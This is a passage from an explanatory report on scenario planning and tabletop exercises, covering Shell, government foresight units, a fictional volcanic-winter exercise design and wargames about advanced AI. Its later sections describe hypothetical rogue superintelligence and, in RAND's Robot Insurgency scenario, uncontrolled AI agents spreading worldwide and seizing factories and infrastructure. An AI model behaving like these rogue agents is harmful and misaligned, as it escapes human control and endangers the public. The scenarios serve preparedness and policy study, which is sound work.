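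The two accounts can overlap, since Wack's team produced more than one round of scenarios before the crisis. Neither is strong evidence that scenarios caused Shell's success. The best-known account comes from the man who ran the work, the case is a single company, and the price rise lifted profits across the oil industry. Because there were several scenarios, one was also likely to resemble what happened, as with the Newport games. A better test would be to find investment decisions from before October 1973 that cited the scenarios and compare them with similar companies' decisions at the time.

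Shell used scenarios for decades, so presumably some people there valued them. But advocates of scenarios sometimes struggled to convince the company's leaders that the work was worthwhile, according to the National Academy of Public Administration, an American body that advises on running government. Shell's planners also failed to foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall. After retiring from Shell, Wack spent 1982 to 1984 at Harvard Business School and wrote two articles for its magazine, according to a textbook published by Berrett-Koehler. The articles did much to spread the method.

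### Foresight units in government

Singapore took up Shell's approach early. Its defence ministry tried scenarios in the 1980s, the government opened a Scenario Planning Office in 1995, and in 2009 it added the Centre for Strategic Futures to look for surprises that the regular national scenarios might miss. The centre's handbook, *Thinking About Tomorrow*, has a separate reading route for officials who need to convince colleagues that foresight is useful, so some colleagues apparently still need convincing, even in a government well known for this work.

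In Britain, the Government Office for Science publishes the Futures Toolkit, a manual that civil servants can follow without hiring a consultant. It covers the steps in the food example, including finding the main axes of uncertainty and stress-testing a policy. The office also wrote five scenarios for AI in 2030 as the government prepared for its 2023 AI safety summit. They were based on five uncertainties, including how capable AI would become, who would control it and how safe it would be. In one scenario, AI falls short of expectations. A two-by-two grid can't hold five uncertainties, so the office had to choose combinations by judgement.

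The European Commission's research centre turned scenarios into a board game, the Scenario Exploration System. Each player represents a policymaker, a business or a civil society group, and pursues a long-term goal with limited resources as the scenario unfolds. Another player represents the public and judges their actions. Groups usually play through two contrasting scenarios, so a player can see a strategy succeed in one and fail in the other, which is much harder to learn from reading a report.

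Officials tend to enjoy such games but may not use them in their work. *Serious games to save the planet* (Public Policy Design, 2023) describes a 45-minute game about farming policy and citizen involvement that British civil servants played in 2023. When the organisers asked how players could apply it at work, one answered, "Hard to say in my current role, but I really enjoyed the session".

### Canada's AI security scenarios

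Canada has a permanent foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada, whose staff helped facilitate one of the more ambitious government scenario exercises on advanced AI. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, gathered about 30 people in Ottawa for the one-day exercise. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the design and results.

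The organisers considered three uncertainties. AI progress by 2030 could follow any of five courses, from a stall to exponential growth. People might or might not be able to control the systems reliably, and there might be many leading developers, two or only one. These possibilities give 30 combinations (5 × 2 × 3), from which they picked five scenarios. In the table, "superintelligence" means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at most or all mental work.

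| Scenario for 2030 | What it assumes | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Capabilities barely advance, but use spreads | Misuse by criminals and hostile states |
| Precarious Precipice | AI does many expert tasks and may be one breakthrough from far more | People gradually lose their role in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Several companies or states control superintelligence | War between them |
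| Hyperpower | One company or state controls it | Global tyranny |
| Rogue superintelligence | Nobody controls it | Human extinction |

Cass-Beggs and da Mota favoured extreme cases because governments tend to neglect them. They included two scenarios with controllable superintelligence because some companies are aiming for it, although they think such control is highly unlikely on short timelines. These are sensible reasons for a training day, but they mean that participants should not judge how likely superintelligence is from its presence in three of the five scenarios. The Precarious Precipice is already dated in one respect, because it describes AI agents in 2030 finishing coding tasks that would take an expert hours or days, which agents were already doing in 2026.

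Participants who discussed the stall concluded that wider use of existing AI would be enough to transform national security. Those who discussed Hyperpower saw nuclear conflict as a leading risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too large. They thought the mere belief that someone had built superintelligence could set off such a conflict. Some doubted that superintelligence would solve the world's problems, since many persist for lack of political will rather than lack of ideas.

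Cass-Beggs and da Mota sorted the possible responses into two groups. "No regrets" actions, such as protecting whistleblowers and hardening networks against cyberattack, are useful in most or all of the scenarios. "Necessary bets", such as emergency plans to shut down a rogue system, address the worst outcomes of a particular scenario. Planners conventionally act on the first group and keep the second ready, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend starting on both because AI might advance too suddenly to leave time for preparation. They call the cost relatively modest.

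The bets have no costings, and some of them conflict. The list for the stall includes removing regulations to speed up AI adoption, while the list for the Precarious Precipice includes international limits on adoption. A government cannot fully do both, and would need something like the food ministry's table, with costs added, to decide which to put first.

It is hard to tell what effect the day had. The organisers report what participants said but not whether anyone's views changed. Canada's AI strategy, released in June 2026, did not address security or military matters, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis forum *What Security Benefits or Risks Should the Government of Canada Consider*, to which da Mota contributed. Officials may have used the scenarios in unpublished work. Another piece from the Network cites the CIGI report and argues that Canada should plan for human-level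 AI precisely because it will not be the country that builds it.

### The US Coast Guard's Long View and Evergreen

The US Coast Guard has traditionally rewarded people for reacting well. In 1998 it began a scenario exercise called Long View, which became Project Evergreen after the September 2001 attacks and has run in cycles of about four years. Scoblic studied the programme qualitatively for his dissertation and later published the findings in New America's *Strategic Foresight in U.S. Agencies*.

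Evergreen departs from the textbook method by having no focal decision. In *Project Evergreen's Long-Range Strategic Planning* (2014), Joseph Dufresne, the officer who ran its third cycle, and Charles Thomas, a scenario consultant, explain that the Coast Guard did not think it knew which questions to ask about its future. Hundreds of officers, enlisted members and civilians have taken part. In the third cycle, participants worked with five scenarios of the maritime world and imagined a Coast Guard suited to each. An officer told Defense Media Network, in *Project Evergreen*, that the scenarios are set 25 years ahead because that is far enough to shake people out of their current beliefs. The resulting strategies, however, were for immediate use.

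Scoblic found that repeated exercises gave leaders a structure for thinking about the future, which led them to think about it more. He found that the exercises also affected what leaders did in the present, although managers often treat attention to the future as a distraction from today's work. The exercises cost little, and even sceptics within the service believed they had value. Scoblic argues that officials concentrate on the short term partly because the distant future is so uncertain. If he is right, longer terms of office or better incentives would not be enough, and officials would also need a way to handle that uncertainty.

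Supporters credit the programme with some large changes. Dufresne and Thomas list maritime domain awareness (keeping track of everything at sea that could affect security), the merger of the service's safety and operations branches into combined commands, and its Arctic work. The Coast Guard put more emphasis on preparing for Arctic missions in 2005, after its foresight work suggested that melting ice would open new sea routes, according to Government Executive's *Federal Foresight Community of Interest Turns Five* (2019). The National Academy of Public Administration says Evergreen also helped the service prepare for the opening of Cuba.

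These claims are plausible, but they come mostly from people close to the programme or friendly to foresight. Scoblic's study has no comparison agency, so we cannot separate Evergreen's influence from that of events. After September 2001, any coast guard would have wanted to know more about approaching ships. The study provides much stronger evidence that participants changed how they thought than that they judged the future more accurately.

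Dufresne and Thomas report that when the Evergreen team tried to set up a group to carry out a strategy, find it a senior champion or measure budget proposals against it, the work usually went to an already overloaded office and was "dead on arrival". Workshop participants were often the wrong people to design a solution. The strategies also did not fit into the planning system. They cut across several programmes, so no programme manager could adopt one alone, and they were far too broad for budget meetings about narrow technical items. The service can learn from a scenario workshop that it will have more to do in polar waters, but not what its next ship should look like.

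In response, the team stopped writing strategies and instead listed "strategic needs", the demands the service would have to meet in the future, leaving the solutions to the offices responsible. It then tailored this material for particular users, such as leaders at a planning forum or staff drafting guidance for later budgets. In an interview with the IBM Center for The Business of Government (2017), the programme's manager still described the link to budget initiatives as a challenge. The manager had involved the directorates that define what the service needs to buy, relied on face-to-face meetings, and had the Coast Guard's second-in-command sign the reports.

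None of this closed the gap. In 2020 RAND reviewed the documents that feed into the Coast Guard's budget and concluded that "none of them has a robust connection with the work that Evergreen does". *The Coast Guard* (2022), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, quotes this conclusion and also blames the service's culture. The report extracted about 300 tasks from eight Coast Guard strategy documents and found that 65 per cent only redirected existing people and equipment. It also scored the documents for strategic thinking. None got more than 3 points out of 15, while a Marine Corps planning document got all 15. The contrast is probably overstated, because one person did the scoring and chose the Marine document because that service had just remade itself. The Arctic is a more telling case because foresight did reach strategy there. Yet CNAS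 notes that government auditors found in 2016 that the Coast Guard had no way to tell whether its Arctic work was achieving anything.

Scoblic and RAND can both be right, because he studied how people thought and RAND studied paperwork. According to Dufresne and Thomas, many senior leaders came to see Evergreen's main purpose as producing officers who think strategically. The Naval War College's games between the world wars seem to have worked in much the same way, through players who later became planners. Testing whether Evergreen influenced the Coast Guard this way would require comparing the later decisions of officers who took part with those of similar officers who did not.

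The programme has continued and now includes games. *Paratus Futurum* (Ziegler, 2024) describes a strategy game that RAND developed for it. In 2025, the programme released reports on space, Antarctica, the seabed and "gray zone" competition, meaning hostile acts short of war (Shapiro, 2025, *How the Coast Guard is planning for the 2040s and beyond*).

### Getting scenarios into decisions

The Coast Guard's difficulty is common. Scoblic found that foresight programmes across the US government only occasionally affected policy, and that *Global Trends*, the intelligence community's well-known report on the long-term future, had little direct impact. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American water utility whose planners wrote diverse scenarios and handed them to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few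 people wanted to take part.

Shell's history suggests that the remedy is to put leaders in charge, but they may steer the exercise away from whatever they find implausible. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, which has long run American human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a 20-year strategy, and planners chose a team of unconventional thinkers from outside the leadership. In one of the team's three scenarios, the centre linked NASA with commercial and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the leaders, many of whom thought commercial human spaceflight unrealistic, rejected the scenarios and wrote more familiar ones. The centre later formed partnerships with industry and adopted much of the rejected idea. The study's leader, who had worked at NASA for more than three decades, credits the scenarios with starting the change. But commercial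 companies were soon flying, and the centre would have had to respond to them even if the retreat had never happened.

A foresight unit needs enough independence to raise unwelcome possibilities and enough access to decision-makers for someone to act on them. Government Executive reports that effective American units sit close to the top of an agency but outside its daily decisions. Scoblic proposes a foresight advisory board that reports to the president's office, though he thinks presidential support would matter more than the board's form. The National Academy of Public Administration recommends tying foresight to risk assessment, routine policy work and the annual budget. The Coast Guard's experience suggests that the budget is the hardest of these to tie to foresight, because someone has to turn a broad future need into a specific item that competes with others for money.

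Governments can also make scenario planning compulsory, as Australia is doing for large companies' reporting on climate risk. Chermack and colleagues describe a study by Wade and others of public reports from 24 major Australian companies. Most of the companies gave little detail about how they built their scenarios or what they assumed, and many seemed to treat the work as a formality. Some relied on outside consultants, so their own managers may have learned little from it. Only some could point to a concrete change in their investments, business model or handling of risk.

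## How is a catastrophic-risk exercise designed and run?

Official guides to exercises set the purpose before the scenario. FEMA, the US emergency management agency, has planners base their priorities on risk assessments and on problems found in earlier exercises. Its doctrine, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), sets out a cycle of design, play, evaluation and improvement. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* is stricter and says the team should not design anything until the sponsor can state a problem.

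This section illustrates the steps with an exercise set in the fictional country from the food-shock scenarios. All the numbers are fictional. A huge volcano has erupted in the tropics and dimmed the sun, and harvests will fall around the world. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 led to crop failures in Europe and North America the next year, but no government has faced such a loss with today's population and grain trade. Twelve officials will spend a day working through this scenario.

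### Objective, players and starting situation

A learning objective describes what players should be able to do by the end. In HSEEP's model example, city staff must receive, write and send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes, as their emergency plan requires. An evaluator can check this by timing them. Our country has no plan for a volcanic winter, and so no such standard, but the exercise can still have a specific objective. Players will commit to a use for the country's grain before they know how bad the next harvest will be, name the official who can order it, and write down what evidence would change their minds. "Raise awareness of volcanic risk" would be a poor objective because almost any discussion of volcanoes would meet it.

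NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends no more than three or four objectives. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), repeating advice that Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College gave in 1966, recommends choosing one main aim, either giving players experience or gathering information. The main aim of the eruption exercise is to give players experience.

The twelve officials form four teams of three, representing the prime minister's office, the agriculture ministry, the finance ministry and the government of a neighbouring country that supplies all the imports. Foreign ministry staff who know the neighbour well play its government. Each team needs its own goal, or the players will drift into polite agreement. The neighbour's goal is to keep bread cheap at home until a spring election.

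Organisers need to consider rank when choosing players, because junior officials may say they would refer the matter upwards, and a very senior one may silence everybody else. Mouat's (2025) slides on how games settle results list "Senior Officer Present" as one method. NATO's handbook warns that some players refuse to make any decision for fear of looking foolish. The organisers should promise beforehand that nobody will pass individual choices on to managers, and keep that promise.

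The starting situation should fit on a page. The country uses ten million tonnes of grain a year, of which people eat six and farm animals four. It grows six, imports four and holds a reserve of two. On 1 September this year's harvest is in, and half of the coming year's imports have arrived. Scientists expect the next harvest to be 10 to 30 per cent smaller than usual and cannot narrow the range before March.

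Organisers often want to add much more detail. NATO's handbook tells them to assume that players will not read a dense packet in advance, and suggests maps, mock news reports and short cards instead. Too little detail is also a problem, because players fill the gaps with different assumptions and spend the first hour arguing about them.

### Information, injects and decisions

Each team also gets a card with facts that the others lack. The agriculture ministry knows how much feed each kind of animal eats. The finance ministry knows that two banks would fail if farmers lost their animals without compensation. The exporter knows that its stores are fuller than it has announced. Splitting the facts this way keeps one confident player from working out an answer alone. But it is also a mistake to put a vital fact on only one card, because its owner may not mention it.

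Injects keep the situation moving. In HSEEP, the planners list each one with its time, sender, recipient, message, the response they expect and the objective it serves. Filling in the last column is a good way to find injects that are only there for drama. The eruption exercise has two main ones:

- **10:20, port authority to the prime minister's office.** "Our neighbour has stopped loading grain 'for inspection'. Two million tonnes of our order are still on its docks, and it has given no date for release."
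- **11:35, news report to all teams, dated 1 December.** "Two respected forecasting centres disagree about next summer's harvest. One expects a loss of 12 per cent and the other 28 per cent. Meanwhile, farmers have heard that the government may slaughter livestock, and some are hiding animals."

After the first inject, the organisers expect somebody to contact the exporter's team within 15 minutes. If nobody does, they can use a contingency inject, the HSEEP term for an event introduced when players miss an expected step. For example, a journalist might phone the prime minister's office to ask why the ships are late.

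Players who get a new message every few minutes only react to messages. Players also lose interest if the story goes the same way whatever they do. Smith and colleagues describe how the facilitator of the Canadian pandemic game updated the news between rounds to reflect the players' actions.

At the end of each round, every team fills in a one-page decision sheet with one action, its cost, who has the authority to order it, how likely the team thinks a 30 per cent loss is, and what would change the decision. NATO's handbook recommends such sheets because they force players to set priorities and give the analysts a record. Teams often avoid deciding by proposing to "set up a task force", and the facilitator should then ask what the task force would decide.

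The limit on actions can cause some of an exercise's results. The Canadian players also had one action per turn, and some blamed this limit for their neglect of gender. The neglect may reflect how governments behave under pressure, or the rule may have caused it, so it is worth discussing in the debrief.

### Adjudication

The players decide for the governments they represent, including the exporter's, but someone has to decide what everyone else does. For example, the government might offer farmers money to slaughter some of their animals voluntarily, and the players would want to know whether the farmers accept.

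With fixed rules, the organisers look up the result of each decision in a table they wrote beforehand. For example, an offer at full market value might bring in half of the animals. This method is quick, treats every team alike, and works well when somebody knows the real quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence describes a game that Major General J. M. Grierson ran in 1905 about a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to carry the British army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game, only 22 ships were in operation by the tenth day, and the crossing took 34 days. Nobody has comparable figures for how farmers would respond in a volcanic winter, so a table would present guesses as if they were data.

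An expert umpire can rule on actions that no table covers. For example, an agricultural economist might rule that pig farmers accept the offer and dairy farmers refuse, which brings in a third of the animals. As in the Prussian army's "free" games, the result depends on the umpire's beliefs. If the players do not trust the ruling, they will argue with the umpire instead of with each other.

In a matrix game, the players argue about whether an action will succeed before the umpire rolls for the result. One simple house rule starts the chance of success at 50 per cent, adds ten points for each sound argument in favour and subtracts ten for each one against. The finance team argues that the payment is above the market price, and the agriculture team adds that the farmers' union supports the scheme. The exporter's team objects that farmers expect prices to rise and will gain by waiting. The chance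 of success is therefore 50 + 10 + 10 − 10 = 60 per cent. The umpire rolls a number from 1 to 100, and anything up to 60 is a success. (With two ordinary dice, a total of seven or more gives nearly the same chance, 58 per cent.) The roll is 71, so the offer fails, and the umpire explains that farmers sell only their oldest animals and keep the rest.

Counting arguments is crude because some matter much more than others. An objection that the government had no legal power to pay, for example, would have deserved far more than ten points. Fluent speakers can also make a weak plan sound strong. Mouat lists several sources for odds, including trials, historical analysis and personal judgement, but for an unprecedented event the umpire often has little except judgement, and another umpire could reasonably have said 45 or 70 per cent.

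The method is still useful for training because players have to explain why a plan would work, and they see that a sensible plan can fail. They also see how quickly the chance of success falls as a plan depends on more steps. If a plan needs three independent steps to succeed, each with a 60 per cent chance, the plan has about a 22 per cent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

Most games mix these methods, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation. The eruption exercise uses fixed arithmetic to calculate grain, and argument and dice to determine how people react. The umpire can rule out anything physically impossible.

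### The day itself

| Time | Date in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | | Briefing, team cards and one practice ruling |
| 10:00 | 1 September | Round 1: first inject at 10:20, decisions by 11:10 |
| 11:10 | | Break, while the umpire works out the results |
| 11:30 | 1 December | Round 2: second inject at 11:35, decisions by 12:30 |
| 12:30 | | Lunch |
| 13:15 | 1 March | Round 3: spring forecast, consequences and final decisions |
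| 14:15 | | Break, in which players write down their own lessons |
| 14:30 | | Debrief |
| 15:45 | | Agree who will follow up each finding |
| 16:15 | | End |

The players' main dilemma, in the first round, is whether to slaughter half of the country's farm animals. If the exporter keeps the grain on its docks, normal consumption will use up the reserve by next September. If the harvest is also 30 per cent smaller and imports have stopped, the country will have 4.2 million tonnes of grain, but its people eat six million a year. Slaughtering half of the animals now would save two million tonnes of feed and raise the total to 6.2 million, just enough for people, with almost nothing for the remaining animals. Waiting until March would save only one million tonnes, leaving people about seven weeks short of grain.

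But if the exporter releases the grain, trade continues, and the harvest falls by only 10 per cent, the country will have plenty of food without killing any animals, and if the government has killed them, it will have ruined thousands of farmers unnecessarily. Asking for more research does not help, since the scientists cannot give an answer before March.

In the third round, the umpire rolls dice in front of the players to decide the spring forecast, so the organisers can't choose an ending that fits their message. A team that acted early may find that the slaughter was unnecessary, but it should still be able to defend the decision.

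The organisers first need to test the exercise with colleagues. The test might reveal, for example, that players try to avoid the dilemma by rationing bread, and that the umpire has no figure for how much this would save.

### The debrief

During play, people are busy and see only their own part of the crisis. The finance team may not learn until the debrief that the exporter had full stores and would have traded grain for fertiliser. Players can then trace a bad result back to a question that nobody asked. They can also separate bad luck from bad judgement, and consider which of the day's problems exist in their real jobs. Without the debrief, they may remember little except the ending, which in this exercise depends on dice.

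In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli define a debrief by four features. The participants work out lessons for themselves, the purpose is improvement and not appraisal, the discussion concerns specific events, and the information comes from more than one source. A facilitator who lectures the players loses the first of these, and a manager who uses the session to grade them loses the second. The eruption exercise sets aside 75 minutes, and the facilitator should cut the third round short before taking time from the debrief. These questions would suit it:

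- What did your team know on 1 September that another team needed, and when did you share it?
- How likely did you think a 30 per cent loss was when you decided about the animals? What would have changed your decision?
- Would you decide the same way again if you did not know how the forecast turned out?
- Which results came from the dice, the rules or numbers that the organisers invented?
- Who in our real government could order the slaughter, and under which law?
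- What will you personally do about this before the end of the month?

There is fairly good evidence that debriefs help in general. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples containing 2,136 teams or individuals. Those who held debriefs did better than a control group, or than they had done before, by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The paper reports this as a 25 per cent improvement, which matches a gain in percentiles and does not mean 25 per cent fewer mistakes. The average team with a debrief would do better than about 75 per cent of teams without one, instead of the 50 per cent expected if debriefs had no effect.

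Three of the results were unusually large, and the average effect falls to 0.54 without them. Excluding these outliers also weakens the evidence for some popular advice about debriefs. Debriefs with a facilitator had an average effect of 0.75, compared with 0.25 for those without, but only two samples lacked a facilitator, and the 0.75 falls to 0.53 without the outliers. With the outliers excluded, highly structured debriefs also did no better than moderately structured ones (0.56 and 0.54). Video recordings made little difference even with the outliers included. The average session lasted 18 minutes, and longer ones showed no clear advantage.

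A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) covered 61 studies and found a larger effect, 0.79, according to Muñoz et al. (2022). An appraisal from the Australian Catholic University (ACU) describes the meta-analysis's quality as "on the lower side". The studies varied in design, the appraisers found no analysis of how much results differed between studies, and checks for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results) gave mixed results. The two reviews probably share many studies, so the second is not independent confirmation of the first.

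Neither review is about catastrophic risks. In the 2013 review, 28 of the 46 samples came from medicine and 40 involved simulated tasks. Many of the studies did not randomly assign people to groups. Effects were much larger for subjective ratings of performance (1.07) than for objective measures (0.58).

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli included only studies that measured performance both before and after a debrief, so the tasks had to be ones that people could repeat and researchers could score. Treating a simulated patient is a task of this kind, unlike choosing whether to slaughter a nation's livestock. The benefit of debriefing probably extends to sharing information between teams, but we can be much less sure that it extends to judging how likely a catastrophe is.

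### The after-action report

The organisers then write up what they found and what should change. In HSEEP, evaluators compare what happened with what should have happened and keep asking why until they reach a basic cause. Suppose the players in the eruption exercise delayed the slaughter because they weren't sure who could order it. They were unsure because the law allows compulsory slaughter only to control disease, and it is that narrow because its drafters hadn't considered a shortage of feed. A report that stopped at "players were slow to decide" would probably lead to more training, when the government needs to change the law.

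Under HSEEP, participants at a meeting then agree on an owner and a deadline for each corrective action, and somebody tracks the actions until they are complete. But completing an action may not fix the problem. In the doctrine's own example, an exercise reveals confusion between the organisations that respond to chemical spills, so the city plans a seminar on their roles. Holding the seminar completes the action even if everyone remains confused. A better action for the fictional country would be for a named lawyer to draft the missing power by 1 March, and for the organisers to check in a later exercise whether officials can find and use it.

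The report should also separate what the exercise revealed about the real government from the facts invented for the scenario. The gap in the law exists with or without an eruption, but the organisers invented the 30 per cent harvest loss, so next year's risk assessment should not present it as a finding.

### Realism, length and repetition

Players need to believe in an exercise, but NATO's handbook warns that a desire for realism can ruin it by distracting them from their decisions. A sensible compromise is to be accurate about whatever the objective depends on. The eruption exercise needs the real laws, the real chain of authority and believable arithmetic for grain, but it can leave out the chemistry of the volcanic cloud. The Long Game Project, which helps organisations run tabletop exercises, describes its approach as "rules-light but experience heavy". This suits officials who will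 play only once or twice and don't want to spend the morning learning rules. The project's founder admits that measuring the effect on behaviour is very challenging.

A two-hour exercise is easier to fit into a minister's diary, but it leaves time for little more than one decision. With 15 minutes of briefing and 30 of debrief, 75 minutes of play remain, or about six minutes of speaking time for each of twelve people. Over two days, players can see the results of early choices, negotiate properly and recover from mistakes, but senior people may send deputies or leave after lunch. A short format would suit the question of who can order a slaughter, while a long one is better for learning how an early decision limits later ones.

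For training, eight two-hour sessions are often a better choice than two eight-hour days, since players can try again after a debrief. The samples in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's review averaged about three debriefs each, so their results describe more than a single event. Organisers should change the story each time, or players will remember the answer. The same officials could face an eruption in one session, a crop disease in the next and an electricity grid failure after that, each time having to commit before the evidence is complete. HSEEP also recommends a series that becomes more complex over time. A single long event makes more sense when the aim is to bring together people who rarely meet, or when the crisis is so unfamiliar that players need a day to understand it.

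## What have exercises about advanced AI shown?

In exercises about advanced AI, players respond to a technology whose abilities are still disputed, so designers have to invent the technology as well as the crisis it causes. Many of these exercises concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition.

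The best-known programmes provide different kinds of evidence. RAND's analysts work from notes of what players said. The designers of Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build AI, have pooled what they remember of 43 games. For the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, this report relies on players' written accounts of their own games.

### RAND's "Day After" exercises

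RAND used "The Day After" exercises to study nuclear proliferation before adapting them to information warfare, according to RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare*. The AGI version lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who agree on advice for the president, and the facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They question the expert, discuss options from their imaginary staff and recommend a response. In the second turn, the crisis gets worse or changes unexpectedly, and at the end the players review their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what could have prevented it.

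The short format lets RAND repeat each scenario with different people. Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. That works out to 13 or 14 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. The scenario opens with a huge cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. Nobody controls the agents, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to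 take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

Of the 50 players, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations, and 17 were current or former government officials. The mix varied greatly between runs. One group had 11 current or former officials, while another had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior.

In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If rogue AI agents were responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. Because a government could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, players wanted faster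 ways to trace an AI-enabled attack. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications, isolating suspect data centres and preparing to disable dangerous robots.

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable, how to switch off some without switching off all, or how much a shutdown would harm the economy. Private companies own most of these machines and may have imported them, so a shutdown would need cooperation from firms at home and abroad. Two groups discussed the public's role but could not agree on whether civilians should help by destroying dangerous machines themselves. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the phone and computer networks the government needed to organise its response.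 The other three did not raise this, which is a good reason to give the same scenario to several groups.

These gaps are the most useful result because officials can check them outside the game. They can find out whether anyone in government has both a list of the systems to disconnect first and the legal power to disconnect them. The finding about blame is less informative, because the organisers withheld the attacker's identity and made that uncertainty one of the main decisions in the first turn, so players were bound to discuss it. The scenario also had the government already considering military action and a shutdown of digital systems.

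Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues measured what players talked about. A note-taker in each run listed the issues, capabilities and ready-made plans that players wanted, including any that the discussion only implied, and analysts then compared the notes. An item on the final list may therefore be an analyst's inference rather than a player's request. The team doesn't describe surveying the players or contacting them later. It also doesn't report what players concluded when they looked back at their first decisions. This would have been useful because any group that recommended action against China in the first turn learned in the second that it had chosen the wrong enemy.

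The team plans to run the scenario again with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as a quick way to trace the attack. This should be more informative than repeating the original, because it would test whether players do better with the capabilities they asked for.

### RAND's other scenarios

RAND has published results from other scenarios since October 2025. Several of these reports share the title *Infinite Potential*. One covers six runs of Two Moonshots, about a race between the United States and China (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Another covers ten runs of Viral Uplift, about AI and biological weapons, with 119 participants (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026). *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials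 playing cabinet members.

| Scenario | Runs | The crisis | What players disagreed about or had to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI in 12 months, then a US company says it has reached AGI and asks for government support | Whether being first gives a lasting advantage |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Unknown attackers, later identified as rogue AI agents, take over machines and infrastructure | Who was responsible |
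| Viral Uplift | 10 | A virus made with AI escapes and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to get similar weapons | Whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who misuse them |
| European exercises | 3 | Criminals use a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, then an equally capable model with few safeguards becomes free to download | When cyberattacks become a national crisis |

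In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations followed from what they feared most. Players more worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or slow down China's. Those more worried about threats to humanity would give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected AGI to give whoever got it first a decisive advantage also wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. An exercise like this can help colleagues find the belief behind a dispute. For example, two officials who argue about energy permits for data centres may really disagree about whether it matters who reaches AGI first.

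The players in Viral Uplift gave top priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. Surveillance also helps against natural outbreaks, which makes it a robust option but means we learn little about AI from their choice. The players also disagreed over whether AI transforms biological threats or only adds to them. That question is more specific to AI, and scientists could help to settle it.

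Shamir and colleagues report that, without agreed criteria for a national crisis, the European officials spent time debating what they were facing when they could have been responding to it. In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the company whose model the criminals were using, so acting against it meant admitting a failure. The officials also had to rely on the company's own account of the risks, and they concluded that governments need independent experts to evaluate AI models. In the second turn, the freely downloadable rival removed most of the influence the government had gained by working with one company.

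RAND also used five exercises to study what companies and civil society could do. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) recommends that insurers, investors and major purchasers reward safe practices, and that smaller companies using AI name an executive responsible for it. The paper combines the exercises with interviews and a literature review, which is reasonable for policy advice but makes it hard to tell what the exercises contributed.

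### Intelligence Rising

Unlike RAND's players, who respond to one government's crisis, players in Intelligence Rising cause crises for one another. The game began as an unstructured role-play in 2018, and researchers from Oxford and Cambridge gave it rules the following year. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes four teams, usually the United States, China and two technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent.

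Each turn represents two years. Teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. A team may take two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which AI advances lead to which. It can keep its actions or its research secret. One company might sign a treaty against risky research and continue the research in private, while China's team tries to steal results from Alphabet. The facilitator then works out what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic power. The tree leads up to "radically transformative AI", which could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe.

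The study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its evidence is the experience of the three authors who ran them. A fourth author, who had not run any, asked each of the three to list what policymakers need to know, what kept happening in the games and how their own views had changed. The three then worked together to sort their answers into groups.

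They remembered a good deal of conflict. Spying and cyberattacks were common, and teams often stole AI models or research secrets too late in the game for the victims to recover. Companies lectured governments about safety while neglecting it themselves. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked to stop the leader from deploying its AI. In about a third of the more recent games, China moved against Taiwan, mainly because of its chip factories. This slowed AI progress but did not stop it.

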